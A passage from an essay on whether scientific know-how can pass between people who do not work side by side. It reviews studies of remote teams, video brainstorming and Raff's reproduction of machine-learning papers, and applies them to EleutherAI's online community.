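| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
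| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

In remote teams, little-known researchers were the most likely to miss out on conceiving the research. Two remote authors with the same number of citations had a 33 per cent chance of conceiving the work together, but only 23 per cent if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In teams from one city, the chance stayed at about 34 per cent regardless of the difference in citations, perhaps because many of these pairs were students and their supervisors. Beginners in remote teams may therefore get little practice in research taste, for example in the EleutherAI summer programme projects where mentors had already chosen the question.

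Lin and colleagues could not tell whether collaborators met in person. They counted two researchers at different universities in Pittsburgh as working on site, even if the two only emailed each other. They also left out conference papers, in which machine-learning researchers publish much of their work.

To test how distance affects new ideas, marketing researchers Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned 602 people to pairs that met either in person or by video, and asked them to think of creative uses for a product, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*. Andrews (2022), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, reports that the pairs who met in person had 15 to 20 per cent more ideas. When Brucks and Levav repeated the test with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, those who met in person had about 15 per cent more. Pairs on video were at least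 as good at choosing their best idea.

Brucks and Levav's comparison is the most convincing of these because they assigned participants at random, but it covers a single task done in pairs. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that they excluded a group of engineers in Poland who met in a hotel conference room and ignored the instructions.

Something specific to video seems to cause the drop in ideas. People on a call kept their eyes on their partner's face, while people in a room looked around, and those who noticed more of their surroundings had more ideas. Brucks suggested turning the camera off. EleutherAI's members communicate almost entirely by text, with no face to watch, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

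### Whether the cost has fallen

Carl Benedikt Frey, a co-author of the paper on breakthroughs, had reached a different conclusion about recent decades two months before it. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, studied more than ten million research teams in eleven fields between 1961 and 2020. Remote teams did worse on average over the whole period, but since 2010 they had been more likely than teams in one place to produce breakthroughs, according to the University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*. The university linked this to better tools, such as Google Drive, Zoom and Slack, all released between 2011 and 2013.

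The timing fits, but many other things changed in science after 2010. Lin and colleagues, with a larger sample, found that in every period remote teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs. It isn't clear why the two papers disagree. Papers from the 2010s had less time to collect citations, so the recent trend is the hardest to measure.

Van der Wouden and Youn found that the advantage of learning from someone nearby had grown steadily since 1975, despite email and the internet. This could be true even if remote teams have become better at making discoveries, because a team can combine its members' skills without any of them learning the others'. EleutherAI did this when it used Anthony's knowledge of communication between GPUs. Similarly, Van der Wouden recommended local collaboration for a supervisor and a PhD student but thought that distant teams could work well when each member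 contributed a part.

Distance may also matter because people who are far apart have fewer personal ties. Head, Li and Minondo (2018) found that mathematicians at the world's top 1,000 departments cited distant colleagues less, but that controlling for ties such as having written a paper together, worked in the same place or shared an adviser removed about half of the effect. The remaining effect of distance had weakened over time, while the effect of ties had not. A citation shows only that someone knew of a paper, not that they could do what it describes. Still, if ties explain much of the effect of distance, an online group might overcome part of it by introducing people to each other.

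Scientific collaboration does not seem to be spreading steadily over longer distances. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) modelled how strongly distance discouraged collaboration among about 3,400 institutions. This effect was fairly stable until about 2018 and then grew sharply until 2021. The growth began before the pandemic, so remote working can't be the whole explanation. The study tracked whom researchers chose to work with and did not measure what they learned.

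Brucks told CORDIS that the disadvantage of video calls would probably not weaken as people got used to the software, since experienced engineers had shown it too.

### Reproducing papers with and without a reply

None of these studies tested whether a person at a distance could make someone else's method work, as the laser builders had to. Raff (2019) came closer in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers by writing his own code, without looking at the original code. He reproduced 162 of them, or 63.5 per cent, counting a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least three quarters of its claims.

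He also emailed the authors of 50 papers with questions. The last row of the table follows from his totals.

| Authors | Papers | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Not contacted | 205 | 139 | 68% |

Raff excluded papers by friends, colleagues and anyone else he knew well, so the replies came from people he was not close to. If the replies caused his success, they are good evidence that people can pass on know-how by email. He recalled that the papers he failed to reproduce often left out a step or a setting, or described something ambiguously. An author could fix any of these in a few lines. In Collins's terms, these gaps are concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, and the authors would have learned from Raff's questions what he needed to know.

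But a reply may also be a sign of a better paper. An author who answers a stranger's questions may also describe methods carefully and keep good notes, while one whose result depended on luck, or who can no longer get the program to run, has a reason not to reply. Raff would then have succeeded more often with the papers whose authors replied, even if he had never read their emails. He also suggested that getting an answer encouraged him to keep trying, and persistence mattered, since one of his reproductions took four and a half years of occasional work.

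In a fairer test, a colleague would collect the replies and pass on a random half. All the papers in the comparison would then have helpful authors, so any difference in success would come from reading their replies.

Raff was also only one person, working mostly on subjects that interested him. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one, and he wondered whether authors were leaving out details of how they had set up their clusters. EleutherAI's volunteers had to work out such details for GPT-NeoX-20B, so Raff's high success rate when authors replied to him may not apply to that kind of work.

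### Private teams and a public server

The studies apply best to EleutherAI's core contributors, who worked much like other remote teams. If they resembled the retailer's engineers, the experienced members lost little by working apart, while beginners got less feedback than they would have in an office. But experience is hard to define here, since even the skilled programmers among the early members were mostly new to training large language models.

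These studies apply much less well to people who only read the channels. Lin and colleagues studied co-authors, Brucks and Levav studied pairs, and Emanuel and colleagues studied employees of one company. All three studies compared people near their partners with people far from them. Most of EleutherAI's readers had no nearby laboratory that trained large models, and without the server they would have had only papers and code. For them, the useful comparison is between reading the discussion and not reading it, which none of the studies made.

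Public discussion could make up for some of the lost feedback, even if experts on EleutherAI's server write fewer comments than they would in an office. Hundreds of people can read each comment there, so more people may learn from it than from a comment on one engineer's code at the retailer, which mainly helps that engineer.

Readers who never post would still miss part of the benefit. About half of the extra feedback at the retailer came after the reviewer's first comments, when engineers asked follow-up questions. Lurkers can read these exchanges but can't get their own questions answered. Working apart also made some engineers less willing to ask. When they no longer sat near their teammates, women got feedback from 14.7 per cent fewer people per change, while the number for men stayed almost the same. A server with thousands of strangers might discourage beginners even more, although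 Phang and colleagues thought its informal tone had the opposite effect.

An online group could test whether tacit knowledge travels without co-location by giving all newcomers a project's finished code and papers, and giving some of them, chosen at random, access to its discussion as well. After a few months, everyone could try to train the same small model or find the same planted bug. If those who had read the discussion did better, they would have learned something from it that was not in the code and papers, without meeting anyone.
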